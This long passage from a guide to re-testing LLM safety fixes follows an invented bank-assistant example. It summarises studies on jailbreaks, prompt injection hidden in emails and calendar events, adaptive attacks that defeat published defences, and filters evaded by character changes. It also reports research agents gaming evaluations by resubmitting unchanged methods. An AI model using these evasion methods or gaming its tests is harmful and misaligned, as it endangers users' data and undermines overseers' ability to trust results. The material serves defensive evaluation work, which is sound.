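Kaur gives three conditions that a safety test must meet to support a claim about a system in use. The test must have enough trials to separate a real effect from chance (statistical sufficiency). Its inputs must represent those the system will receive in use (distributional validity). Passing must reflect a general resistance to harm rather than learned responses to particular prompts (structural generalisation). Repeats and confidence intervals help only with the first condition.

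For that condition, Kaur works out how much a test with no harmful responses should change someone's mind. Suppose an unsafe system responds harmfully to a share p of prompts, and an acceptable system does so half as often. The unsafe system has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent prompts, and the acceptable one has a (1 − p/2)ⁿ chance. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

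Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The ratio multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe, so a test result with a ratio near 1 barely changes them. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a clean result gives a ratio of about 0.07, which lowers a 50% chance that the system is unsafe to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the chance falls only to 44%.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen ratio. To cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of ten, a tester needs 458 prompts if p is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur sets the ratio at 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the initial odds that the system is unsafe. If those odds are even and L is 100, the required ratio is 0.01, which takes 915 prompts if p is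 1%. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds, and Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also finds that, with 520 prompts and a p of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence of safety as one harmful response. A single harmful response is still evidence of safety because an unsafe system would be expected to give about five. Kaur treats the question of whether a system can ever produce a particular harm separately. One reproduced success shows that it can, while a clean result provides almost no evidence either way.

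The same reasoning applies to human red teamers and automated attack programs. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts with a p of 0.1%. But if the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds, its failure provides no evidence of safety. A high ASR therefore doesn't by itself make a test informative. The bank's saved attacks become less informative in the same way if the bank trains its assistant on them.

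Kaur warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each in response to the last reply, has run one trial. Another trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed.

Kaur then audited eight public test suites by calculating their power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. If the rate of harmful responses fell from 1% to 0.5%, the power would range from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. AdvBench would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each version of the system. Yet seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough that a system with a 1% rate of harmful responses would have less than a 5% chance of producing none. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a common harm is unlikely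 but too small to compare two fairly safe systems.

The audit is better evidence of the suites' size than of their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied them to every suite, including one that measures over-refusal and another of multiple-choice questions. The power calculation also treats the two versions as separate samples, so a paired test might need fewer prompts when both versions tend to fail on the same ones.

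On the second condition, Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

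Kaur also reviewed nine public documents in which developers describe their models' safety. Only one result included exact numbers for both the harmful cases and the total. That result, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, was four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. The report didn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

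Kaur's reporting template includes the unit of each trial, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation within groups. For its first re-test, the bank would report 69 successes in 400 attempts, with one attempt per attack, along with the number of objectives the attacks targeted and the correlation between results for the same objective.

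## Applying a fix and re-testing it

After the bank's fix, 69 of the 400 saved attacks succeeded, down from 204. A replay covers only attacks the team already had, so the bank has more to test before it releases the fix.

### The re-test sequence

The full re-test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the baseline. Keep a working copy of the unfixed assistant with its results and run record, and write down the release rules before anyone sees how the fixed version performs.
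2. Change one thing. If the release will include a new system prompt and a stricter filter, test each alone as well as both together.
3. Replay the exact cases on both versions.
4. Run close variants, which pursue the same objectives by the same methods in new words.
5. Run the held-out attacks, and give the developers only the totals.
6. Run the harmless requests and a sample of the assistant's ordinary tasks.
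7. Apply the release rules, then release the fix, revise it or add another safeguard.

Testers should also run the variants on the unfixed assistant as a baseline. Suppose ten of 100 reworded attacks succeed on the fixed assistant. If 60 of the 100 succeed on the unfixed one, the fix has worked well, but if only 12 do, the new wording was weak to begin with and the test provides little evidence about the fix. Someone other than the fix's developers should write the variants, because developers will tend to think of the changes they have already allowed for.

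The team runs the held-out attacks late because it can use them only a few times. Each time developers revise a fix in response to a held-out result, they favour fixes that happen to do well on those particular cases. The team can use the replay and the variants to reject a poor fix before running the held-out attacks.

To continue the invented example, suppose the bank had kept 100 of its 400 attacks from the developers, withholding every attack for certain objectives rather than picking individual prompts. Of the 100 held-out attacks, 51 succeeded before the fix and 17 after it. Among the 300 visible attacks, successes fell from 153 to 52. Both rates fell from 51% to about 17%, so nothing suggests that the fix works only on cases the developers had read. If 40 of the held-out attacks had still succeeded, the team should have suspected a narrow fix, however good the visible results were.

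### What a replay can establish for each type of fix

A fix can stop every saved attack and still leave the weakness in place. How this happens depends on the type of fix, so a clean replay means different things for different fixes.

| Fix | What a clean replay establishes | How the weakness can remain | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist or filter | The filter catches the saved inputs or the responses to them | The filter matches wording, and the model still complies with whatever gets past | Reworded and disguised variants; a run with the filter off |
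| System-prompt change | The model resists the saved attacks when it has these instructions | The instructions fit the tested situations too closely | Held-out attack families; every model that will use the prompt |
| Retraining | The new weights make the saved attacks less likely to succeed | The model has learned the format of the attacks, or has stopped giving useful answers at all | Attacks in other formats; tests of general ability |
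| Restricted tool permissions | The agent can't complete the harmful action by the saved route | Another tool leads to the same data or action | Other routes to the same harm; a log of attempted tool calls |

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues at Intel (2026) give examples in *Enmo Safety* of how filters and prompts can fail. They built a harness, software that surrounds a model its user cannot retrain. It combines keyword rules, safety instructions, labels around untrusted documents and a check on the output. The keyword rules flagged 38.7% of attack prompts in plain text but only 0.4% after simple changes to the characters. A later version, which reverses such changes before applying the rules, flagged 45.8% of the disguised attacks, but this extra step added no measurable protection. Attacks that the original rules flagged had also succeeded about as often as attacks they missed. An alert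 on a saved attack therefore doesn't prove that the filter stopped it.

A language model proposed changes to the harness after reading examples of failures, all from benchmarks. One clause it wrote for the harness's instructions began "For benchmark tool-use tasks", and the researchers' automatic acceptance test accepted it because it helped on the test cases. A bank's customers do not send benchmark tasks, so a clause like this could improve every test result but do little for the product.

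A different clause made disguised attacks more likely to succeed when they got past the keyword rules. If the rules found nothing suspicious, the harness informed the model that no harm had been detected and instructed it to complete the task. On disguised attacks, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 0% of harmful tool tasks without the harness and 16% with it, while MAI Code 1.1 Flash went from 12% to 28%. Each model was tested on 25 harmful tasks, so each increase amounts to four tasks. Rewording the clause lowered the rates to 0% and 8%, respectively. But on all four models in a wider test, removing or rewording it raised refusals of harmless tool tasks by between 4 and 28 percentage points.

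A prompt that helps one model may harm another. Khan and colleagues developed an early version of the harness on Claude Haiku 4.5 and then used it with GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model. Harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time without the harness and 10.7% with it. Across all the test items, results got worse on ten and better on four, which could be chance, but the rise appeared in every benchmark of harmful requests. The bank should therefore re-test its system prompt if its provider replaces the model, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

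Restricting an agent's tools is the most reliable fix, provided the tool itself enforces the restriction. If the bank's payment tool rejects every transfer that the customer hasn't confirmed in the app, the model can't use it to make an unconfirmed transfer, however the attack is worded, and the team can check the rule directly with ordinary software tests. Replaying the attack then shows very little about the model, which may still try to make the payment each time. The team should log these attempts, because the attack will work again if someone later loosens the restriction. It should also look for other ways the attack could succeed. For example, an assistant that can no longer open another customer's record might still find that customer's address in a shared inbox.

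### How far the effect of a fix extends

The evidence that a fix works in general depends on how different the test cases are from the cases used to make it. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested fixes on attacks that were new but close to the training examples. Their method trains a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the plain request, which it normally refuses. The model in training, called the student, reads the jailbreak and writes a response. For each token in that response, the researchers calculate:

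δ = log P(token | jailbreak, student) − log P(token | plain request, teacher)

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the response already written. If δ is positive, the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does. Training reduces the average gap, which moves the student towards refusal. The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to copy refusals that the teacher wrote in advance.

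The training set contained 100 harmful requests, each in a role-play or scenario jailbreak. The test used 100 new requests in the same style of jailbreak. Before training, 32% to 38% of the test attacks succeeded on the three open models. After training with the new method, the rates were 0%, 0% and 1.1%, and after ordinary fine-tuning they were 0%, 4.1% and 0%. With about 100 attacks per model, even a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, so this test couldn't separate the two methods. The methods differed clearly only when the researchers trained an attack program against each fixed model.

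The two methods also differed on tests of general ability. After ordinary fine-tuning, none of the test attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but its score on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. A team that looked only at the attacks would have preferred this model to the version trained by the new method, on which 1.1% of attacks succeeded but which scored 88.4% in maths. On Qwen3-8B, however, the new method lowered the maths score from 80.8% to 59.2%.

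In an earlier study, *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) moved further from the training cases by altering the attack methods. They tested whether a developer who had seen one successful example of an attack could block the rest of its kind. They used six attack families and three target models that are now old: GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each family, the developers of the fix saw a few examples aimed at one set of harmful requests. The researchers then tested the same method on different requests, and also tested a modified method, such as one with a new story frame or a different encoding.

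*Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* compared five fixes, none of which changed the model that wrote the answers. Four filtered the input, and the fifth added protective text to the user's prompt. The best was a fine-tuned classifier. After seeing one example from each attack family, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the familiar methods and 93.6% on modified ones. These are relative reductions, so a 50% success rate would fall to 0.2% and 3.2% respectively. A filter that matched text patterns also cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but its performance dropped much more than the classifier's on the modified ones. Re-running only the saved attacks would therefore have understated the difference between the two filters.

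Much of the classifier's success came from extra training examples. Peng and colleagues had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of the attacks seen from each family, which cut the classifier's ASR across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. This widens a fix effectively, but if the bank's developers train on machine-written variants, the testers need variants from a different source. Otherwise they will mostly be testing what the filter has already learned.

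The study's check on over-refusal was less demanding. It used real ChatGPT queries from a collection whose creators had filtered out inappropriate content. The fixes had used harmless queries from the same collection, which the researchers suggest partly explains why the classifier refused so few of the test queries. The collection also contains few requests that resemble attacks, the kind a new filter is most likely to block by mistake.

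The widest tests are in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents trained small open models for about 30 minutes at a time and tried to improve the models' scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

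Each hidden benchmark was meant to test the same underlying failure in different circumstances, because a fix for one kind of failure may not help with another. For example, a fix for lying under pressure may not stop a model from lying when a user tells it to. For jailbreaks, the hidden benchmark used an unfamiliar attack family and a different grading method. For prompt injection, it used an agent with tools instead of text tasks. The hidden cases for power seeking differed less, since they were new games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

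The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then picked one of the leading methods for each failure and ran audits in which another model invented new scenarios and held conversations of one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked when the researchers used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

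Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmarks to pick the methods for these later tests, so they treat the audits as the cleaner evidence. However, the audits were weakened by using the same model to invent the scenarios and judge the responses. The researchers also found that training against a single benchmark did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere, so teams whose saved attacks all came from one generator may find that their fix doesn't work on other attacks.

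### Release rules

A team that decides what counts as a pass after seeing the results can usually find a reason to release. Zhou recommends setting thresholds that tie test results to actions, such as blocking a release, asking for further review or starting an incident response. For a safety fix, the team needs separate rules for severe cases, other attacks and harmless requests.

The usual rule for severe cases is zero tolerance, so one confirmed success blocks the release. In the invented example, the bank applies this rule to attacks that reveal another customer's address or make an unauthorised payment. If any of the 69 remaining successes did either, the fix is not ready, even though the overall rate fell by two-thirds. The bank sets the number of attempts in advance, because a team would pass more easily with one attempt per attack than with 60. A person confirms each success before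 it blocks the release, because a judge's false alarms add up over so many attempts.

For the other attacks, the bank requires the upper end of the ASR's confidence interval to be below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and, for simplicity, the bank applies it to the whole saved set. The 69 successes in 400 attempts give a rate of 17.25%, which is under the limit. But even if the bank treats the attacks as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 21%, so the bank needs a better fix or a larger test before it can claim that the true rate is below 20%.

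An overall limit can hide one type of attack that didn't improve at all. Chen and colleagues dealt with this in the way they combined their benchmarks. For each one, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the k shares and takes the kth root. Any benchmark with no improvement, or with a decline, brought the whole score to zero. For example, if a fix closed 80% of the gap for privacy attacks and none of it for payment fraud, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

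The limit on over-refusal should also account for uncertainty. Suppose the bank sends 200 harmless requests to both versions. The old assistant refuses six and the new one refuses eight, because five requests are newly refused and three are newly answered. Refusals rise by one percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.8. The fix passes if the bank will accept a rise of up to five points. If the limit is three points, the bank has to test more requests before it can decide.

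Chen and colleagues used a weaker rule for general ability. They rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval on a benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, scores could fall by about 11 points before this happened. All ten reported methods passed, although the score for following instructions fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged. A smaller test widens the confidence interval, which makes this rule easier to pass but makes the bank's rule on refusals harder to pass, because a wide interval is likely to cross the limit.

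Khan and colleagues put their rules into a program they call a gate, which compared each proposed version of the harness with the current one on a separate set of development cases. The gate accepted a version only if harmful behaviour did not rise, refusals of harmless requests stayed within a set limit, and at least one of the two improved.

The gate wrongly rejected one of the first proposals. Both versions had produced one harmful result, but a platform error had removed a case from the new version's run. The gate compared 1 of 89 with 1 of 90, or 1.12% with 1.11%, and treated the difference as a rise in harm. The researchers changed the gate to compare only cases scored under both versions, then tested the proposal again and accepted it. They kept both decisions in the log so readers can see that the rule changed after a result, and why.

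A rule against any rise in harmful results can also reject a good fix because of one case. Khan and colleagues later wrote a redesign that reduced total failures on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 23 to 21, but harmful results rose from two to three, so the gate rejected it. On 290 new test items, the rejected version produced no harmful results on GPT-5.3-Codex, while the accepted version produced them at a rate of 1.9%. On Haiku, both versions had a rate of 0.5%. These differences are too small to show that the rejected version was better, and the researchers did not reverse their decision based on one run. They note that a rule based on statistical significance would need many more development cases than was practical for them. A less demanding option is to repeat the one doubtful case many times on both versions before rejecting the fix.

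The same gate stopped another redesign, which gave the model a much shorter prompt whenever the keyword rules found nothing suspicious. On the development cases, harmful results on GPT-5.3-Codex rose from two to eight. The new harmful results came from agent tasks that the model had refused with the longer prompt.

Repeated testing can undermine any of these rules. Chen and colleagues checked their agents' 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score by chance. A human team can do the same without meaning to. If a poor fix has a 10% chance of passing each test, it has about a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The bank should set the number of re-tests in advance and report them all.

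### Independent checks and later re-runs

The people who make a fix should not be the only ones who decide whether it works. Zhou suggests dividing the work among developers, an independent validation group and experts in the field, with someone responsible for challenging the safety argument. Chen and colleagues built a similar separation into their software. The agents handed over a trained model, a separate program scored it, and the operating system blocked access to the hidden test data. The scoring program also rejected any method whose code had changed since its approval. The bank can do the same by having its testers load the release version themselves and compare its checksum with that of the version that goes live, so that nobody can edit a version after it has passed.

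Even a fix that passes needs testing again when the system around it changes. In Zhou's framework for regulated software, a fixed set of important cases and past failures runs automatically after any of these changes:

- a new model version or a new model provider
- an edit to a prompt template, or to the method that ranks retrieved documents
- a major update to the documents that the system searches

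An agent's tests also need to be re-run after changes such as a new tool, a wider permission or a different filter threshold. Zhou compares each run with the earlier baseline but does not require identical text. The tests check for broken requirements, such as a weaker refusal or a new leak of private data. Selected tests also run periodically on the live system, with an alert when one that used to pass begins to fail. This can catch a provider's unannounced update.

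For high-risk uses, Zhou also suggests running a new version alongside the existing process and recording its outputs without acting on them. A limited release can follow, with conditions for stopping it written down in advance. The bank could give a small share of customers the fixed assistant and withdraw it if it refused more ordinary requests than the limit allowed.

In regulated fields, a failed re-run may have consequences outside the company. Zhou notes that a significant change in behaviour can require a new assessment or even a notice to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization call for continued monitoring of AI in health care, but Zhou reads such guidance as describing what a developer has to demonstrate and leaving the developer to choose the tests.

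The bank should decide in advance what it will do if a re-run fails. Khan and colleagues store a copy of every version of their harness, so they can restore an earlier one exactly. Restoring an earlier version is the right response when an update has weakened a working fix, but a poor one when the fix itself caused the new problem, because the old version still has the weakness the fix was meant to remove. In that case, the bank may have to switch off the affected tool until a version passes both tests.

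## What saved attacks miss

The bank's generator wrote the saved attacks for the assistant as it was in March. If one of them fails against a later version, the replay result is the same whether the underlying weakness is gone or the assistant now resists only that wording. The second explanation becomes more likely as the set ages, because developers have had more time to fix its cases one by one.

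### Why an old attack can fail while the weakness remains

A fix may respond to an attack's wording rather than the request it contains. Many well-known jailbreaks share long stretches of text that a filter can learn to recognise. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 jailbreak methods on up to eight models, with and without added defences. A small filter called Prompt-Guard cut the attack success rate to about zero for nearly every method that starts from a known jailbreak prompt. For two methods that don't, the rate fell only from 62% to 55% and from 64% to 59%.

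Disguising a harmful request in a familiar way can even make it less likely to succeed. Chu and colleagues took attacks developed on Vicuna, an open model without specific safeguards, and sent them to three of Meta's Llama models. On average, 28% of the attacks succeeded on each model, compared with 31% to 39% of the plain harmful requests. The researchers suggest that the Llama models may detect the signs of a jailbreak as well as the harmful request. Replaying disguised attacks can therefore produce fewer failures than testing the plain requests stored with them.

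Saved attacks can also end up in training data, on purpose or by accident. Replaying them then mostly measures how well the model has learned those examples. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that existing sets of known attacks are so limited that a defence built from them can easily overfit, fitting the examples rather than the general problem.

Finally, real attackers adjust to the system they are attacking. Someone who gets a refusal from the bank's assistant can read it, change the request and try again, but a saved attack stays the same whatever the assistant replies.

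### Early evidence from GPT-3.5

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) tested the March, June and November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Takemoto tried each question with 24 hand-written jailbreaks that people had shared online, and counted a success if any of them got an answer. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. A method that generated new attacks against each snapshot, with up to 25 attempts per question, got answers to more than 80% of the questions on all three.

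A team that only replayed the hand-written prompts would have concluded that OpenAI had removed a third of the problem. Both rates include questions that the model would have answered without a jailbreak. The November snapshot answered 34.4% of the questions that way when it had 25 chances. It answered none of the 30 questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, and on these the contrast is sharper, with the hand-written prompts working on 10% and the new attacks on 60%. The models are long out of date, and GPT-3.5 was also the judge, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

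Chu and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. On 16 February 2024, the general model name for GPT-3.5 began pointing to a newer version, and all but one attack method became less successful. Interpreting this result requires knowing which methods sent the same text in each test.

| Type of attack | How the method produces its text | Result on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | Puts the same text around each question, so a repeat is a replay | Largely stopped working |
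| Encodings and translations | Converts the question by a set procedure, so a repeat is close to a replay | Most largely stopped working |
| GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP | Write and revise new text for each question and target | Fairly stable |

Chu and colleagues do not say whether they regenerated the attacks in the last row every two weeks or sent the original ones again. The result agrees with Takemoto's if they regenerated them, but if they reused them, it shows that some saved attacks can still work after an update. GPT-4's general name pointed to the same version throughout, and only two methods became slightly less effective against it. This supports the view that the update caused the drop on GPT-3.5.

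### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used such attacks to re-test 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the researchers checked the successes by hand.

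Two of the defences change the prompt to keep an agent on its user's task. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks got past them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also beat three filters more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time.

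Part of this gap comes from extra effort, because the adaptive programs could revise their attacks many times with plenty of computing power, while the fixed attacks could not change. When attacking the filters, the programs also received the filter's confidence score, which the bank's customers would never see. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence and did not try to measure how hard it would be.

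Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker. In one comparison, against a defence called MELON, the attack program succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. More than 500 people with little information about the defences took part in an online competition, and together they beat every defence in it. On a subset of the scenarios, the attack program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

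### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test on the same pair of models. Developers trained Gemini 2.5 partly on attacks that had worked in earlier testing (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The attacks hid instructions in material such as an email or a calendar event, and were meant to make the model send a user's private information to the attacker.

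The researchers first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The prompts used five tools that did not appear in the safety training, so the test was harder than a replay of the training examples. The researchers then ran three attack programs directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each program found.

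| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 1,799 saved prompts | 92% | 18% |
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The replay rate and the new attacks' rates are not directly comparable, because the replay rate is an average over many prompts, tools and kinds of private data, while each new rate is for a single attack, chosen because it worked best. The researchers tested each attack on conversations they had not used to develop it, so a high rate means that one text worked in many conversations. Finding the calendar attack that succeeded 94.6% of the time took 2,160 queries to the model.

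The training clearly helped, lowering the average rate across the six combinations of program and tool from about 89% to 42%. But in the replay, the rate had fallen by 74 percentage points rather than 47, and an attacker would choose the best method, not an average one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

The choice of attack program mattered just as much. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP's success rate almost halved on email but barely changed on calendar events, which suggests that the fix did not extend fully to the new tool. Beam Search, however, failed completely on the calendar, so a team that used only Beam Search would have thought the problem was solved.

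Adaptive attacks can also show that a defence works. When the researchers added an instruction not to reveal private information, the calendar rate for Gemini 2.5 dropped from 94.6% to 6.2%. The instruction could hinder users who want the assistant to share such information with someone they trust. The tests covered only the core model, without the other safeguards in Google's products. The Gemini report and *The Attacker Moves Second* share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

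### The case for replay

Old attacks sometimes work better than new ones. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues combined eight defences with three attack programs. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared two sets of attacks on Gemini 2.0, one optimised without the defence and the other, called adaptive attacks, optimised with it in place. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 cases and worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences leave the weakness unfixed but give the attack program poor feedback, so its search stalls. Replaying attacks from before the fix can reveal a weakness that such a search would miss.

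Replay also takes few queries. The bank can send each of its 400 attacks once and get a result the same day. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that generates attacks and stops when a judge accepts one. In the 211 searches with query logs, it needed a median of 24 queries to the target and a mean of 161, and the longest search took 5,589. At a mean of 161, new attacks for the bank's 80 objectives would take about 12,900 queries, plus the computing needed to write them.

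Saved attacks also stay the same between runs, so the bank can compare each one's results before and after a change. One that still works is direct evidence of a weakness and gives the developers an example to investigate. If an update undoes an old fix, replay can catch the fault as soon as the update reaches the test system, but only if the original route has reopened, which it had not in the WebKit case.

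Many old attacks seem to remain useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed observed that attacks found on an earlier version of a model family, such as Grok-2, often worked on later versions with minimal changes. They did not measure this systematically, and an attack that needs even a small edit would fail in an exact replay. Their program also stores successful attacks and, in most runs, uses them as starting points for new searches. More than half of the logged searches succeeded with the starting attacks alone, but the researchers have not isolated the stored attacks' contribution.

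The bank can both replay the exact text of its saved attacks after every change and use them as starting points for new attacks before a major release. A person still has to confirm each new success, because a program like REPRO stops searching and records a success even when the judge raises a false alarm.

### Keeping the set useful

A saved set needs to stay stable enough to compare results over time, but it also has to include new kinds of attack. The bank can do both by keeping its original 400 cases unchanged in every run and adding new attacks alongside them.

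New findings go into separate, dated layers, each with its own ASR. In an invented continuation of the example, 20 of the 400 core attacks (5%) still work in September. The red team then adds 100 new attacks, of which 60 work. Merging the two groups would raise the bank's ASR from 5% to 16% (80 of 500), although the assistant hadn't changed. The bank should report 5% for the core and 60% for the September layer. Like the core, the new layer needs a fresh baseline before the bank tests a fix against it.

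Held-out cases lose their value with use, so they need regular replacement. The team might use a group of held-out attacks for three re-tests, then release it to the developers and hold out a group from a newer layer. Released cases that began in the core stay there but no longer count as held out. The team should move whole objectives or templates at a time, as in the original split.

Over time, some attacks will stop working on every recent version. This can happen to a whole core, as static attacks now almost never succeed on some recent Claude models. Testers should mark these cases but keep them in the bank, because a later update could make them work again. They can run these cases at each major release and skip them in the quicker tests after every prompt edit.

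One failure on each of five versions is not enough to mark a case as quiet, since an attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts. An upper bound of about 5% on the attack's success rate requires 60 failures, or twelve on each version, assuming the rate is the same for all five.

Quiet cases also make the overall rate look better. If 250 of the 400 core attacks are quiet, the 20 that still work are 5% of the core but 13% of the remaining 150. The bank should report both figures and set the rule for marking cases as quiet before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could change the rate by choosing which attacks to leave out.

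### Checking for leaked cases

The team can check whether a model has learned the text of the saved attacks by comparing its responses to them with its responses to fresh paraphrases, which keep each attack's objective and method but change the wording. As with the variants in a re-test, someone outside the development team should write the paraphrases. The team should run both sets on the model versions from before and after the suspected leak.

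Suppose the bank does this for 100 attacks, with these invented results:

| | Successes on the earlier version | Successes on the later version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 points |
| Fresh paraphrases | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 15 points |

The attack success rate fell 25 percentage points more for the saved attacks than for their paraphrases. With 100 pairs, the standard error of this gap would be roughly eight points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The later version seems to respond to the saved wording itself.

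The gap doesn't prove that the attacks entered the training data, because a text-matching filter would also produce it. The team should repeat the test with the filter off and calculate the gap separately for visible and held-out cases. A gap only in the visible cases suggests that developers built a narrow fix from those examples. If the held-out cases show the same gap, their text may have reached the developers or the provider.

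A gap in the held-out cases may also appear because the model has learned the general style of the attack generator, which the paraphrases lack. To check this, the team can set aside a few dozen attacks from the original generator when it first builds the set, and not send them to any model until they are needed. If these unused attacks fail as often as the saved ones, the model is probably reacting to the generator's style. If they succeed as often as the paraphrases, a leak is more likely.

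Even if a model resists the saved attacks and new paraphrases equally well, every saved attack may have been in its training data. Developers can also train on machine-written imitations of the attacks, as Peng and colleagues did, and this might teach the model to resist the paraphrases just as well.

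## Comparing results when the attack generator has changed

Adding new attacks keeps a saved set useful, but the new attacks often come from a newer generator, which makes results hard to compare over time. The attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the target system and the generator that attacked it, so a change in either can change the rate.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported using the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo to test agents running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. The strongest attack supplied with the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US institute and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on other office tasks. According to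 CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other simulated settings.

This version of Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did. But CAISI doesn't give the predecessor's rate under the new attacks, so these results don't show how much of the improvement extends to the new attacks.

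Different attackers can rank the same two systems differently. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a case study on the faithfulness of models' answers rather than on harmful requests, compares eight attacker models on two Llama 3.1 targets. Success rates ranged from 2.5% to 10.3% on the smaller target and from 1.7% to 13.0% on the larger one. The larger target looked safer with six of the attackers and less safe with the other two, which included the most successful attacker. Chance could explain most of these gaps between the targets, but not the differences between attackers.

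### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. Each ASR estimates an underlying probability that depends on what counts as success, which objectives the testers choose and what the attacker is allowed to do. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its own quantity accurately. For example, the objectives must be truly harmful, and the judge's errors must not favour one side.

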